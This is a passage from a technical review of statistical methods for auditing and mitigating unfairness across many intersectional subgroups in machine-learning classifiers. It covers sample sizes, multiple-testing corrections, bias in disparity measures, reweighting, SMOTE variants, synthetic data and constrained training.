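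Watson and colleagues calculated the total number of patients needed for 80% power when the true positive rate is 75% in both groups and the prevalence is 25%. The total is about 900 if the disadvantaged group makes up 50% of patients, 1,200 if it makes up 25%, 2,600 if it makes up 10% and 23,000 if it makes up 1%. When the group makes up 25% of patients, lowering the prevalence to 1% raises the total from 1,200 to 30,700.

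Even these samples establish fairness only loosely, since a ratio of 0.80 allows a true positive rate of 60% in one group and 75% in the other. Watson and colleagues took this limit from the 80% rule to make their results comparable with other work, and they stress that the right margin is an ethical and clinical judgement. The required sample also depends on which rate is compared. Under the same limits, showing that two groups have equal false negative rates of 25% takes 11,100 patients, even though this is equivalent to showing equal true positive rates of 75%, because a ratio of 1.25 allows a false negative rate to rise only from 25% to 31%.

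A published test of a model that detects a gene mutation in images of lung tumours compared patients of European and Asian ancestry. Only 6.1% of the 1,465 patients, or about 89, were of Asian ancestry. At the overall prevalence of 25%, about 22 of them would have had the mutation. The sample could reliably show equal specificity (the share of people without the mutation whom the model correctly classifies), but not equal true positive rates.

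When a subgroup is small, whether a classifier passes a fairness test can depend on where the burden of proof lies. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* contrasts an optimist, who presumes that a classifier is accurate enough for every group until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who presumes the opposite. If the required accuracy is 70% and a subgroup has 30 members, then under the paper's formulas the optimist accepts the classifier if it classifies at least 17 members correctly, while the pessimist requires at least 25.

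The optimist's rule could also discourage data collection, because a larger sample makes it easier to prove a failure. But in the paper's experiments on 18 datasets, adding data generally improved both the optimist's and the pessimist's scores, because the classifiers became more accurate.

### Testing many pairs

Eight subgroups form 28 pairs. If the auditor tests each pair at the 5% level and the classifier treats all eight subgroups alike, the expected number of false alarms is 28 × 0.05 = 1.4. The probability of at least one false alarm is about 51% when the subgroups are equally large. It would be 76% if the tests were independent, but they aren't, because each subgroup appears in seven of them.

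A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.05/28 = 0.0018, which keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* recommends this correction for independent groups, but the 5% limit also holds for dependent tests, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

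The correction raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 3.12. Detecting a difference between true positive rates of 80% and 70% then requires (3.12 + 0.84)² · 0.37/0.10² ≈ 580 ill patients per subgroup, twice the original 290. The table below extends the calculation to more subgroups. The totals apply when the auditor samples each subgroup separately and 10% of patients are ill.

| Subgroups | Pairs | Ill patients per subgroup | Total patients |
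|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 290 | 5,800 |
| 8 | 28 | 580 | 47,000 |
| 40 | 780 | 870 | 347,000 |
| 2,592 | 3.4 million | 1,560 | 40 million |

Most of the growth in the total sample comes from having more subgroups. Going from 2 subgroups to 2,592 multiplies the number of subgroups by 1,296 but the requirement per subgroup by only about 5. A better test cannot remove this growth. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) proves that any test that can distinguish a largest gap of zero from one of at least ε, and is right 99% of the time, needs a total sample at least proportional to the number of groups divided by ε². The paper proposes a weaker measure of disparity to reduce the requirement.

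Auditors can also accept a weaker guarantee against false alarms by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of reported disparities that are false. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which uses each test's p-value. This is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true disparity. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times the chosen rate divided by the number of tests. It reports every disparity up to that point. For example, if there are 28 tests, the chosen rate is 10%, and the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.03, the procedure reports at least ten disparities because 0.03 is below 10 × 0.10/28 = 0.036. The Bonferroni correction would report only those with p-values of at most 0.0018.

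In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) argue that wrongly flagging a subgroup does less harm than wrongly certifying that a classifier treats it well, so flags can meet a weaker statistical standard than certifications. They audited COMPAS, the criminal risk score, on 58 subgroups defined by race, gender and age, using records of 6,781 people. Their method flagged subgroups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the average and limited the expected proportion of false flags to 10%.

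For certification, Cherian and Candès require confidence bounds that hold for all subgroups at the same time. They scale the margin of error to each subgroup's size, because a single margin wide enough for the smallest subgroup would be too wide to be useful for the rest. Scaling gives usable bounds for many more subgroups, but looser bounds for the largest ones.

A subgroup can be too small for either standard to flag. If a test on five people can't produce a p-value below 0.05, it can't meet either threshold in these examples, so the absence of a flag doesn't show that the subgroup is treated fairly.

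### Why the largest gap is usually too large

Many audits skip testing and just report the largest gap between subgroups' estimated rates. On average, this exceeds the true largest gap, because sampling error raises some estimates and lowers others, and the highest and lowest estimates tend to be the ones with the most extreme errors.

The bias is easiest to see when there is no true disparity. Suppose the approval rate is 50% for everyone and an auditor divides a sample of 1,600 people into k equal groups of n people. The standard error of each group's rate is √(0.25/n). The expected gap between the highest and lowest group rates is this standard error multiplied by the average range of k draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.13 for two draws and 3.53 for sixteen.

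| Groups | People per group | Expected largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 2 points |
| 4 | 400 | 5 points |
| 8 | 200 | 10 points |
| 16 | 100 | 18 points |
| 32 | 50 | 29 points |

A classifier with no real gap between groups therefore appears to have an 18-point gap when the auditor uses four two-valued attributes, compared with 2 points for one attribute. The apparent gap grows because smaller groups make each estimate noisier, and because the highest and lowest estimates are drawn from a larger set.

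Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in six summaries of disparity, including the largest gap, the highest-to-lowest ratio and the largest difference from the average. They simulated 5,000 people divided equally into 5 to 150 groups, and every summary overestimated the true disparity. They also proved that three of the six are biased upward.

A classifier may seem less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands only because there are more languages. Combining attributes also creates more groups, so noise may account for part of the rise in ε that Foulds and colleagues found in the COMPAS data when they added race to gender.

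An audit may also identify a subgroup as the worst treated only because of chance. In the benchmark results of *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, the subgroup with the lowest accuracy had ten or fewer members in 4 of the 18 datasets, and only two members in two of those.

Lum and colleagues propose measuring disparity by the variance of the rates across groups, because its bias has a simple formula:

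expected variance of the estimated rates = true variance + average sampling variance

The auditor can estimate the sampling variance from the data and subtract it from the variance of the estimated rates. If 16 groups of 100 people all have a true rate of 50%, each group's estimate has a sampling variance of 0.25/100 = 0.0025. The estimated rates would therefore have an expected variance of 0.0025 even with no disparity, and subtracting the sampling variance brings this to zero on average. Lum and colleagues set negative results to zero.

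The correction needs a second step when the auditor wants a confidence interval. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original data, with replacement, and recalculates the measure each time. Each new sample adds its own sampling error to the error already in the data, so the original correction removes only about half of the noise. Lum and colleagues tested their "double-corrected" estimator, which subtracts both errors, on 100 simulated groups averaging 50 people each. The table gives the percentage of 95% intervals that contained the true variance.

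| Simulated groups | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

For a classifier trained on the Adult data, the uncorrected intervals indicated that true positive rates differed across races and across age bands, but after the correction both intervals included zero. This does not show that the classifier was fair. The smallest racial group made up 0.9% of the test set (about 130 people) and the smallest age band 0.1% (about 15 people), too few to determine whether it treated them fairly.

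The variance describes how much rates differ overall, but it does not identify the worst-treated group or estimate the largest gap. An auditor can compare the observed gap with what chance would produce. With 16 groups of 100 people and a common rate of 50%, the gap exceeds about 24 points only 5% of the time, so a smaller gap is not good evidence of any disparity. But subtracting the 18 points expected by chance from an observed gap would not give the true gap, because the bias shrinks when one group is truly far above the others and another far below. The same two groups then come out highest and lowest in nearly every sample.

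A more recent proposal, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), corrects each subgroup's disparity separately. It defines the "significant excess" as the distance between zero and the nearest end of the disparity's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. If a subgroup's approval rate is 15 points below everyone else's and the interval runs from 4 to 26 points below, the excess is 4 points. If the interval runs from 20 points above to 50 points below, the excess is zero.

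This prevents noise from being mistaken for unfairness, but it gives a subgroup with no detectable disparity the same score as a subgroup with too little data to detect one. Averaging the excess across subgroups to get the overall score makes the problem worse. If one large subgroup has an excess of 8 points and the auditor adds nine subgroups that are too small to produce a significant result, the overall score falls from 8 points to 0.8, even if the classifier treats all nine badly.

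## Pre-processing with many groups: reweighting, resampling and synthetic data

Small subgroups also limit what a bank can do about a disparity once it has found one. Pre-processing changes the training data, and most of its formulas accept any number of groups, including forty. But most methods designed for intersectional fairness use in-processing or post-processing, according to Gohar and Cheng. One difficulty is that pre-processing requires certain data from every subgroup, such as at least one member with each outcome, and a small subgroup may not have them.

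### Reweighting

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) illustrates reweighting with ten job applicants, five men and five women. The employer accepted four of the men and two of the women, or 60% of all applicants. If acceptance had nothing to do with gender, the employer would have accepted three men and three women. Each person's weight is the expected number of people with the same gender and outcome divided by the actual number. An accepted woman gets 3/2 = 1.5, an accepted man 3/4 = 0.75, a rejected woman 2/3 = 0.67, and the one rejected man 2/1 = 2. In the weighted data, the acceptance rate is 60% for both genders.

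In general, the weight for a person in group a with outcome y is

w(a, y) = P(a) · P(y) / P(a, y)

where P(a) is the group's share, P(y) is the share of people with the outcome and P(a, y) is the share with both. During training, an error on a person with a weight of 2 costs as much as errors on two ordinary people.

Kamiran and Calders assume an attribute with two values. If it has more, they suggest picking the disadvantaged group and merging everyone else, which leaves any differences within the merged group uncorrected. The formula also works without merging, because a can range over all k subgroups. With two outcomes, that gives 2k weights, or 80 for 40 subgroups. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, extended reweighting this way by coding race and sex as a single attribute, with values such as "Black female". The documentation of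 AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit, describes a version of reweighting that accepts a list of protected attributes.

Now suppose 30% of 1,000 people have the positive outcome, and one subgroup has ten members. The expected number of positive members in that subgroup is 3. The table shows the weights for different actual numbers, and how often each would occur by chance if the subgroup's true rate were also 30%.

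| Positive members | Probability | Weight on each positive member | Weight on each negative member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | undefined | 0.70 |
| 1 | 12% | 3 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 23% | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 27% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.75 | 1.17 |

With one positive member, everything the model learns about success in this subgroup comes from one person's record, which counts three times, including any mistakes in it. With no positive members, the formula divides by zero. The bank can still reduce the weights on the ten negative members, but the subgroup's positive rate stays at 0% because there are no positive records whose weight it could increase. If the true rate were 10%, 35% of samples of ten people would contain no positive members.

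The subgroup in this table has no true disparity, but its weights differ from 1 in 73% of samples because reweighting responds to sampling noise.

Reweighting also leaves the subgroup's total weight unchanged. One person weighted at 3 and nine weighted at 0.78 add up to 10, so the subgroup still makes up 1% of the training data. Reweighting removes the association between group and outcome, but it gives the model no more information about the subgroup. Unequal weights reduce that information. By a standard formula (the square of the total weight, divided by the sum of the squared weights), these ten people provide about as much information as seven people with equal weights.

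### Why the weights must be joint

An invented example shows the problem that Chen and colleagues describe, in which weights for a second attribute can disturb the weights for the first. An employer has records of 1,000 promotion decisions, for 400 white men (60% promoted), 100 white women (40%), 100 Black men (40%) and 400 Black women (20%). The employer reweights for race, then calculates gender weights from the reweighted data and multiplies the two sets of weights.

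| Weighted promotion rate | Original | Race weights | Race, then gender | Joint weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 56% | 40% | 36% | 40% |
| Black | 24% | 40% | 44% | 40% |
| Men | 56% | 47% | 40% | 40% |
| Women | 24% | 33% | 40% | 40% |

The second step raises the weight of promoted women. Most of the women are Black, so this also raises the promotion rate for Black employees, which the first step had already corrected. This creates an 8-point racial gap in the opposite direction.

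The employer could keep alternating until both attributes balance, but the subgroups might still be unequal. In the gerrymandering example of Kearns and colleagues, every marginal group has a rate of 50%. If those decisions were the training data, all the weights for race alone and gender alone would be 1, so reweighting would change nothing. Joint weights would reveal the problem but couldn't repair it, because no Black woman in the data has the favourable outcome and no Black man has the unfavourable one, and half of the eight weights are undefined.

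### Resampling and interpolation

For learning algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate or drop records until each combination of group and outcome reaches its expected size. Uniform sampling chooses the records at random. Preferential sampling first trains a model to score everyone, then duplicates or drops the records closest to the boundary between the two outcomes, on the theory that discrimination affects borderline cases most. If a subgroup of ten has one positive member and the expected number is three, both methods add two copies of that person's record.

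Copies encourage a model to memorise. As Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, explain, a decision tree trained on copied examples draws very small regions around them, and new cases rarely fall inside. Their alternative, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, creates new examples between existing ones:

x_new = x_i + λ · (x_j − x_i)

Here x_i is a member of the rarer outcome class, x_j is one of that person's five nearest neighbours in the same class, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If x_i earns $30,000 and x_j earns $40,000, then λ = 0.3 gives a synthetic person who earns $33,000 and whose other features also lie 30% of the way from x_i's values to x_j's.

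SMOTE balances outcomes without accounting for groups, which can make a disparity worse. In the Adult census data, 24% of people have a high income, and 86% of those are men, so SMOTE generates synthetic high-income records mostly from men's records. Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021) found in *Bias in Machine Learning Software* that SMOTE widened the difference in true positive rates between men and women from 24 to 37 percentage points with logistic regression.

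Their own method, Fair-SMOTE, balances groups and outcomes together:

1. Divide the training data into cells, one for each combination of group and outcome. Sex alone makes four cells. Sex and race, each with two values, make eight.
2. Find the largest cell. Every other cell must grow to this size.
3. To create a person, pick a random member of the cell and that member's two nearest neighbours in the cell.
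4. For a category such as occupation, copy the value of one of the three at random. For a number, usually shift the first member's value by 0.8 times the difference between the two neighbours.
5. Train a model on the balanced data, switch each person's protected attribute, and delete anyone whose prediction changes. Chakraborty and colleagues treat such people as having biased labels. In the original datasets, they made up between 3% and 19% of the rows.

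On the Adult data, this reduced the difference in true positive rates to 2 points, though accuracy fell from 83% to 73%.

Fair-SMOTE needs at least three people in every cell, meaning every combination of subgroup and outcome. When Foulds and colleagues divided the Adult data by gender, nationality and race, the smallest subgroup had five members, so at least one of its two cells had fewer than three people. The Adult training set has 19,174 white men, so at least 9,587 of them share an outcome, and every other cell must grow to at least that size. Even a cell that meets the minimum of three would need more than 3,000 synthetic people for each real one.

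Synthetic records add little information when a cell is very small. Suppose ordinary SMOTE expands a cell from 5 people to 1,000. Each of the five has only four neighbours, so SMOTE can pair everyone with everyone else, which makes ten pairs. All 995 synthetic records lie on the lines joining those pairs, so none has an income above the highest or below the lowest of the original five.

The synthetic people are also too similar to one another. Averaged over λ, interpolating between two independent people would reduce a feature's variance to 2/3 of its original value. Two different members of a set of five are slightly negatively correlated, which removes another 1/12 and leaves 7/12 of the variance among the five. The variance among the five is, on average, only 4/5 of the variance in the group they came from, so the synthetic people have about 47% of the group's true variance.

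The average income of 1,000 synthetic people generated from five real members of a subgroup is no more accurate an estimate of the subgroup's average than the average of those five. If the five happen to earn more than the rest of their subgroup, so will the synthetic people. An analyst who treated the 1,000 rows as 1,000 real people would calculate a standard error at least 14 times too small, since √(1,000/5) ≈ 14.

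The favorable theoretical results for SMOTE depend on large samples, so they offer little reassurance about small subgroups. *Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples* (2026) proves that the synthetic distribution approaches the true one when the original sample is large enough. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) proves that SMOTE generates almost no synthetic people near the edge of the original group's range, although the affected region is small in a large sample. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) compared SMOTE with simple class weights, using two strong learning methods, and found no difference on any of four measures. The comparison tested rare outcomes rather than small subgroups, but it suggests that interpolation adds little beyond the change in weight.

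Balancing outcomes also disturbs calibration. Fair-SMOTE raises or lowers every subgroup's positive rate to about 50%. If a subgroup's real rate is 10%, this multiplies the odds of a positive outcome by 9, and a model whose inputs identify the subgroup will give a member with a true probability of 10% a score near 50%. In a subgroup with a real rate of 40%, a member with a true probability of 40% will also score near 50%, so the same score corresponds to different true probabilities in different subgroups. Intharah and colleagues describe independent studies in which resampling for rare outcomes caused large overestimates of risk that recalibration did not always correct.

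Synthetic records belong only in the training data. If a bank runs SMOTE before it sets aside a test set, some synthetic training records will be near-copies of people in the test set, and the results will look too good. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE resample the whole dataset before splitting it. They cite a review of premature birth research in which the near-perfect results of more than 20 studies collapsed when the reviewers split the data before resampling.

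### Aligning the features of each group

The disparate impact remover, which Feldman and colleagues introduced in 2015, changes the features but not the outcomes. It aims to stop a model from inferring a person's group from features such as income. For each feature, it finds each person's rank within their group, then replaces their value with the value at the same rank in a distribution shared by all groups. If the 80th percentile of income is $50,000 in one group, $60,000 in a second and $75,000 in a third, the method takes the median, so everyone at the 80th percentile of their group gets an income of $60,000. The method can also move each value only part of the way, to preserve more of the original information.

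The method does not use outcomes, so a subgroup with no positive members causes no division by zero. But it needs enough members in each subgroup to estimate the whole distribution of every feature. With ten members, the 90th percentile depends on one or two people, and even the median has a standard error of about 14 percentile points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 members. A member whose income is at the subgroup's true median could easily receive the income of someone at the 36th or 64th percentile.

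Adjusting one feature at a time also leaves the relationships between features intact. Two subgroups can have the same income distribution and the same debt distribution, while high earners carry the most debt in one and the least in the other. A model could still tell the subgroups apart, and correcting this would require estimating joint distributions, which takes far more data.

### Borrowing from parent groups

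A small subgroup belongs to several larger groups. For example, Black women over 60 belong to the groups of Black women, women over 60, and Black people over 60. In *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2024) call these larger groups parent groups and use them to create extra members of the subgroup. One collection of tweets has 3,277 from African American men under 45 and 14,171 from men overall.

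The method works on vectors, the lists of numbers that a pretrained model produces from a text or an image. It creates a positive example for a subgroup by drawing one positive example from each parent group and adding them with learned weights. For negative examples, it combines the parents equally and learns a weight for each feature. All subgroups share the same weights because most have too few members to learn separate weights from. Training adjusts the weights so that the synthetic examples resemble real members of the subgroup and of its parents, as measured by the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between two samples. A classifier then trains on real and synthetic examples, with equal numbers from every subgroup.

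The table shows results on four datasets, before and after adding the extra data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate.

| Dataset | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate, best-off subgroup | False positive rate, worst-off subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (text) | 63% → 60% | 25% → 13% | 51% → 35% |
| Numeracy (text) | 70% → 69% | 21% → 14% | 46% → 39% |
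| Hate speech (text) | 81% → 81% | 18% → 6% | 46% → 36% |
| CelebA (faces) | 81% → 76% | 6% → 2% | 34% → 21% |

Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that the method avoids levelling down, because false positive rates fall for both the best-off and the worst-off subgroups. But they base this conclusion on only one kind of error. On the hate speech data, balanced accuracy did not change, so if the overall false positive rate fell, the true positive rate must have fallen by the same amount. On CelebA, the true positive rate must have fallen by at least 10 points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making fewer positive predictions for everyone, which raising the decision threshold could also achieve.

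A control experiment raises doubts about whether the data needs to come from the target subgroup's own parent groups. For European American men under 45, Maheshwari and colleagues also generated data from the parents of the opposite subgroup, African American women over 45, which share no members with the target. On their summary score, where lower is better, ordinary training got 0.52 on the anxiety data, the true parents 0.39 and the unrelated parents 0.40. On hate speech the scores were 0.46, 0.27 and 0.29. The score uses the flawed formula for α-intersectional fairness discussed earlier, but the results for the two kinds of parents are so close that most of the benefit probably comes from adding varied data of any kind. On CelebA, however, the true parents did better than the unrelated ones as the number of attributes increased.

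### Image generators and the chest radiograph study

Image generators can create pictures from a description that includes details about the person. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, adapted Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, to produce chest radiographs. They trained it on about 67,000 real images from a Boston hospital, each paired with text giving the patient's age, race, sex and radiology findings. They then took the findings from real reports and requested an image for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic categories.

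Existing classifiers checked whether each image matched the requested sex, race and age. If an image failed, the generator tried again up to three times before the researchers discarded the request. Each racial category had the same number of requests, about 155,900, so the published counts also show how many requests were discarded in each category.

| Category | Real images | Accepted synthetic images | Requests discarded |
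|---|---|---|---|
| White | 45,102 | 155,728 | 0.1% |
| Black | 13,685 | 155,653 | 0.2% |
| Hispanic | 5,521 | 155,870 | under 0.1% |
| Asian | 2,452 | 97,903 | 37% |

Moroianu and colleagues compared four ways to train a disease classifier: on real images only, on synthetic images only, on a mixture, and on synthetic images followed by real ones. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a condition than to one without it. Across test sets from five sources, training on synthetic images and then real ones improved AUROC the most, by an average of 6.5% over real images alone, compared with 2.7% for the mixture.

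The improvement held for nearly every subgroup. AUROC rose for all eight combinations of sex and race at a Californian hospital and for seven of the eight at the Boston hospital, where it did not change significantly for Asian women. It also rose for all eight combinations of sex and age on all four datasets that recorded age.

The evidence that the gaps between subgroups narrowed is weaker. The table gives the largest gaps by sex and race, with 95% confidence intervals. A missed diagnosis here means the classifier reports no finding for a patient who has one.

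| Largest gap by sex and race | Real images only | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, Boston | 0.149 (0.110–0.188) | 0.149 (0.105–0.193) |
| AUROC, California | 0.051 (0.027–0.075) | 0.038 (0.021–0.055) |
| Missed diagnoses, Boston | 26.0 points (21.3–30.7) | 21.0 points (18.0–24.1) |
| Missed diagnoses, California | 12.3 points (9.6–15.0) | 9.9 points (7.6–12.2) |

The intervals overlap in every row. For sex and age, the gap in missed diagnoses fell on all four datasets, and the intervals did not overlap on two of them. But the AUROC gap grew slightly on one dataset.

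The study also did not include an equally large synthetic set with the original mix of patients, so the benefit might come mainly from having eight times as many training images rather than from the demographic balance.

### Majority patterns under a minority label

A generator trained on few members of a subgroup must fill the gaps with what it learned from other groups. It might produce a typical white patient's radiograph and label it Asian. This does no harm if the disease looks the same in both groups, but if it looks different, the classifier learns the wrong pattern for Asian patients from many examples. In the radiograph study, synthetic Asian images outnumbered real ones by 40 to 1. Training on real images last limits this risk, but about two thirds of the real images were of white patients.

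Several results are consistent with the objection. The generator failed the race check far more often for Asian patients, the group with the fewest real images, and Moroianu and colleagues suggest the small sample is the likely cause. The check caught these failures, but it only tests whether an image contains the features a race classifier relies on, not whether disease looks as it would in a real Asian patient. Asian women were also the one subgroup without a significant improvement at the Boston hospital, though the test set may have included too few of them to detect one. If it had the same racial mix as the training set, only about 280 of its 7,584 images came from Asian patients of either sex.

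The unrelated-parents experiment also supports this interpretation. Unrelated parent groups helped almost as much as the true ones, so the classifier was probably not learning much that was specific to the target subgroup. Maheshwari and colleagues also found that more complex generators produced synthetic data almost indistinguishable from real data, but gave a worse balance of fairness and accuracy. They conjecture that the more realistic data inherited the real data's biases.

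Wang and colleagues recommend borrowing from related groups only where there is reason to think that the groups share the relevant patterns. Checking this requires data from real people. For example, a researcher could train one classifier on synthetic Asian radiographs and another on real ones, then compare them on real Asian patients who appeared in neither training set. That experiment is feasible with 2,452 real images, but a subgroup of ten is too small to set patients aside for testing.

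## In-processing with many groups: constraints, penalties and a search for the worst-treated subgroup

Reweighting sets each person's weight before training begins, so it cannot correct the classifier if it still treats a subgroup badly. In-processing measures disparities during training and adjusts the classifier to reduce them. With forty subgroups, a bank can add a constraint or a penalty for each one. With millions, an algorithm has to search for the subgroup that the current classifier treats worst. Both approaches measure disparities on the training data, where a subgroup may have only ten members.

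### One constraint for every rate

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, reduce fair training to a series of ordinary weighted training problems. For demographic parity, the bank chooses a tolerance ε and sets two constraints for every subgroup a:

approval rate of a − overall approval rate ≤ ε

overall approval rate − approval rate of a ≤ ε

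Each constraint has a multiplier, a number of zero or more that determines how heavily training penalises a violation. The method alternates between adjusting the classifier and adjusting the multipliers:

1. Give every constraint the same multiplier.
2. Use the multipliers to calculate the cost of approving and the cost of refusing each person in the training data. Train a classifier that minimises the total cost.
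3. Measure every subgroup's approval rate under this classifier. Raise the multipliers on violated constraints relative to the others, keeping the sum of all multipliers below a fixed limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no change to the classifier or the multipliers would make more than a small difference.

The result is a randomized classifier, which picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each applicant. This makes it easier to hit a target rate. If one classifier approves 30% of a subgroup and another approves 50%, using each half the time approves 40%. But two identical applicants can receive different decisions.

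Refusing a person costs 1 if that person would repay and 0 otherwise. Approving costs 1 if the person would default and 0 otherwise, plus an adjustment:

λ_a / w_a − Σ λ_b

Here w_a is the subgroup's share, and λ_a is the multiplier on "rate too high" minus the multiplier on "rate too low". The sum runs over all subgroups.

In the four-subgroup loan example, non-white women are 1% of applicants and have an approval rate of 20%, compared with 40% overall. The table shows their training target and weight as the multiplier on "rate too low" grows, with all other multipliers at zero. The target is the decision with the lower cost, and the weight is the difference between the two decisions' costs.

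| Multiplier | Non-white woman who would repay | Non-white woman who would default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve, weight 1 | refuse, weight 1 |
| 0.005 | approve, weight 1.50 | refuse, weight 0.51 |
| 0.02 | approve, weight 2.98 | approve, weight 0.98 |

A small multiplier works like reweighting. A larger one changes the target, so that training treats even defaulters as people to approve. For white men, who are 48% of applicants, a multiplier of 0.02 would change each person's cost by only about 0.02. The effect is smaller for larger groups because the calculation divides by the group's share of applicants. Among 10,000 applicants, approving one more non-white woman raises her group's approval rate by one percentage point, while approving one more white man raises his group's rate by 0.02 points.

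The constraints enter only through weights and targets, so the learning algorithm needs no information about groups. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on mitigation methods, describes the version in Fairlearn, an open-source Python toolkit, as a wrapper around any algorithm that can fit a model and make predictions. The finished classifier can also make predictions without an applicant's protected attributes. The method cannot handle calibration, a criterion that compares people with the same score, because the scores change as the classifier changes.

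Equalized odds needs four constraints per group, two for each error rate. The table uses the earlier example of five races, two genders and four age bands.

| Groups to protect | Number of groups | Constraints for demographic parity | Constraints for equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Marginal groups | 11 | 22 | 44 |
| Intersectional subgroups | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| All of these and partial combinations | 89 | 178 | 356 |

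The overlap between the marginal groups causes no difficulty. Yang and colleagues train classifiers for overlapping groups in a similar way, adjusting one multiplier per constraint and averaging the classifiers.

The computation required grows slowly with the number of groups. The maximum number of rounds in the proof by Agarwal and colleagues depends on the logarithm of the number of constraints, so going from 2 groups to 40 multiplies that maximum by only 2.7 for demographic parity. Avoiding randomization takes much more computation, because the paper's alternative tries many combinations of multipliers and keeps the single best classifier. With four groups, it searches three dimensions for demographic parity or six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues already consider prohibitive. Forty subgroups would require searching 39 or 78 dimensions.

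Subgroup size is a harder limit. The proof bounds how far a subgroup's true rate can deviate from its constraint, and for most kinds of classifier this margin is proportional to 1/√n_a, where n_a is the number of people in the subgroup. If the bank has 10,000 records and a subgroup has 100 of them, the subgroup's margin is ten times that of the overall rate. For equalized odds, n_a counts only members with the relevant outcome. Adding a constraint for a tiny subgroup therefore gives that subgroup almost no guarantee, though it barely weakens the guarantees for large ones.

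The theory therefore gives small groups looser constraints. In their experiments, however, Agarwal and colleagues used the same tolerance for every constraint, from 0.1 to 10 percentage points, which they could do because their groups were large. Three of the four datasets had two groups, and the fourth, the Adult census data, had at most four, defined by gender and a two-valued version of race. The smallest of these had roughly 2,400 people in the training data. On held-out records, the method generally matched or outperformed reweighting, but the experiments did not test subgroups with tens of people.

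### Penalties and adversaries

A penalty replaces the separate constraints with one number for the disparity across all subgroups, which training adds to the error with a weight that the bank chooses. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, use mutual information as the penalty. This measures how much a person's decision reveals about the person's subgroup:

I(A; Ŷ) = Σ P(a, ŷ) · ln [ P(a, ŷ) / (P(a) · P(ŷ)) ]

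The sum runs over every combination of subgroup a and decision ŷ. If decisions are independent of subgroup, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and so is the penalty. For equal opportunity, MIFair calculates the same quantity using only people with a positive outcome.

Since A can stand for a combination of attributes, the formula works for any number of subgroups, and it allows more than two possible predictions. It also detects fairness gerrymandering. In the example where the classifier approves only Black men and white women, the mutual information is 0 for race or gender alone but ln 2 (about 0.69) for their combination, the highest possible value for a yes-or-no decision.

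But the penalty weights each subgroup by its size. In the four-subgroup loan example, white men contribute 0.0098 and white women 0.0099 of the total mutual information of 0.0206. Non-white women, who have the largest disparity, contribute only 0.0009, or about 4%. Training could therefore remove nearly all of the penalty without approving any more non-white women.

Calculating the penalty also requires enough members of every subgroup. Neural networks usually train on small batches of records, and a subgroup with a 2% share is absent from 27% of random batches of 64, while one with a 1% share is absent from 53%. Monnier and colleagues avoided this problem on the Adult data by using all 33,916 training records as one batch, which is practical for a small table but much less so for millions of images.

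Their main test on Adult used eight subgroups defined by sex, race and relationship status, each with two values. Each subgroup made up between 2% and 48% of the records. With a strong enough penalty, all the subgroups' rates came within 20 percentage points of each other, a loose standard. Results were somewhat weaker for equal opportunity, especially for non-white subgroups. Only a quarter of people in the data have the positive outcome, so the estimates for this criterion use far fewer records.

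A second test, with 20 subgroups, shows how much the penalty can reduce accuracy. Without the penalty, accuracy was 84.6%, and a subgroup's rate of high-income predictions differed from the overall rate by an average of 5.5 percentage points. At the strongest penalty reported, the average difference fell to 1.0 point and accuracy to 78.8%. An older penalty method reduced the difference to 0.1 points, with 76.0% accuracy. A classifier that predicts a low income for everyone would have no disparity and about 75% accuracy. Both methods therefore lost most of the original classifier's advantage in accuracy over that trivial rule.

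An adversary estimates the same kind of dependence by inferring each person's group from the classifier's predictions. It needs one class per group, so forty subgroups require a forty-way classifier. A separate adversary for each attribute would be simpler, but it would miss gerrymandering, because the decisions in that example are statistically independent of race and of gender when each is taken separately.

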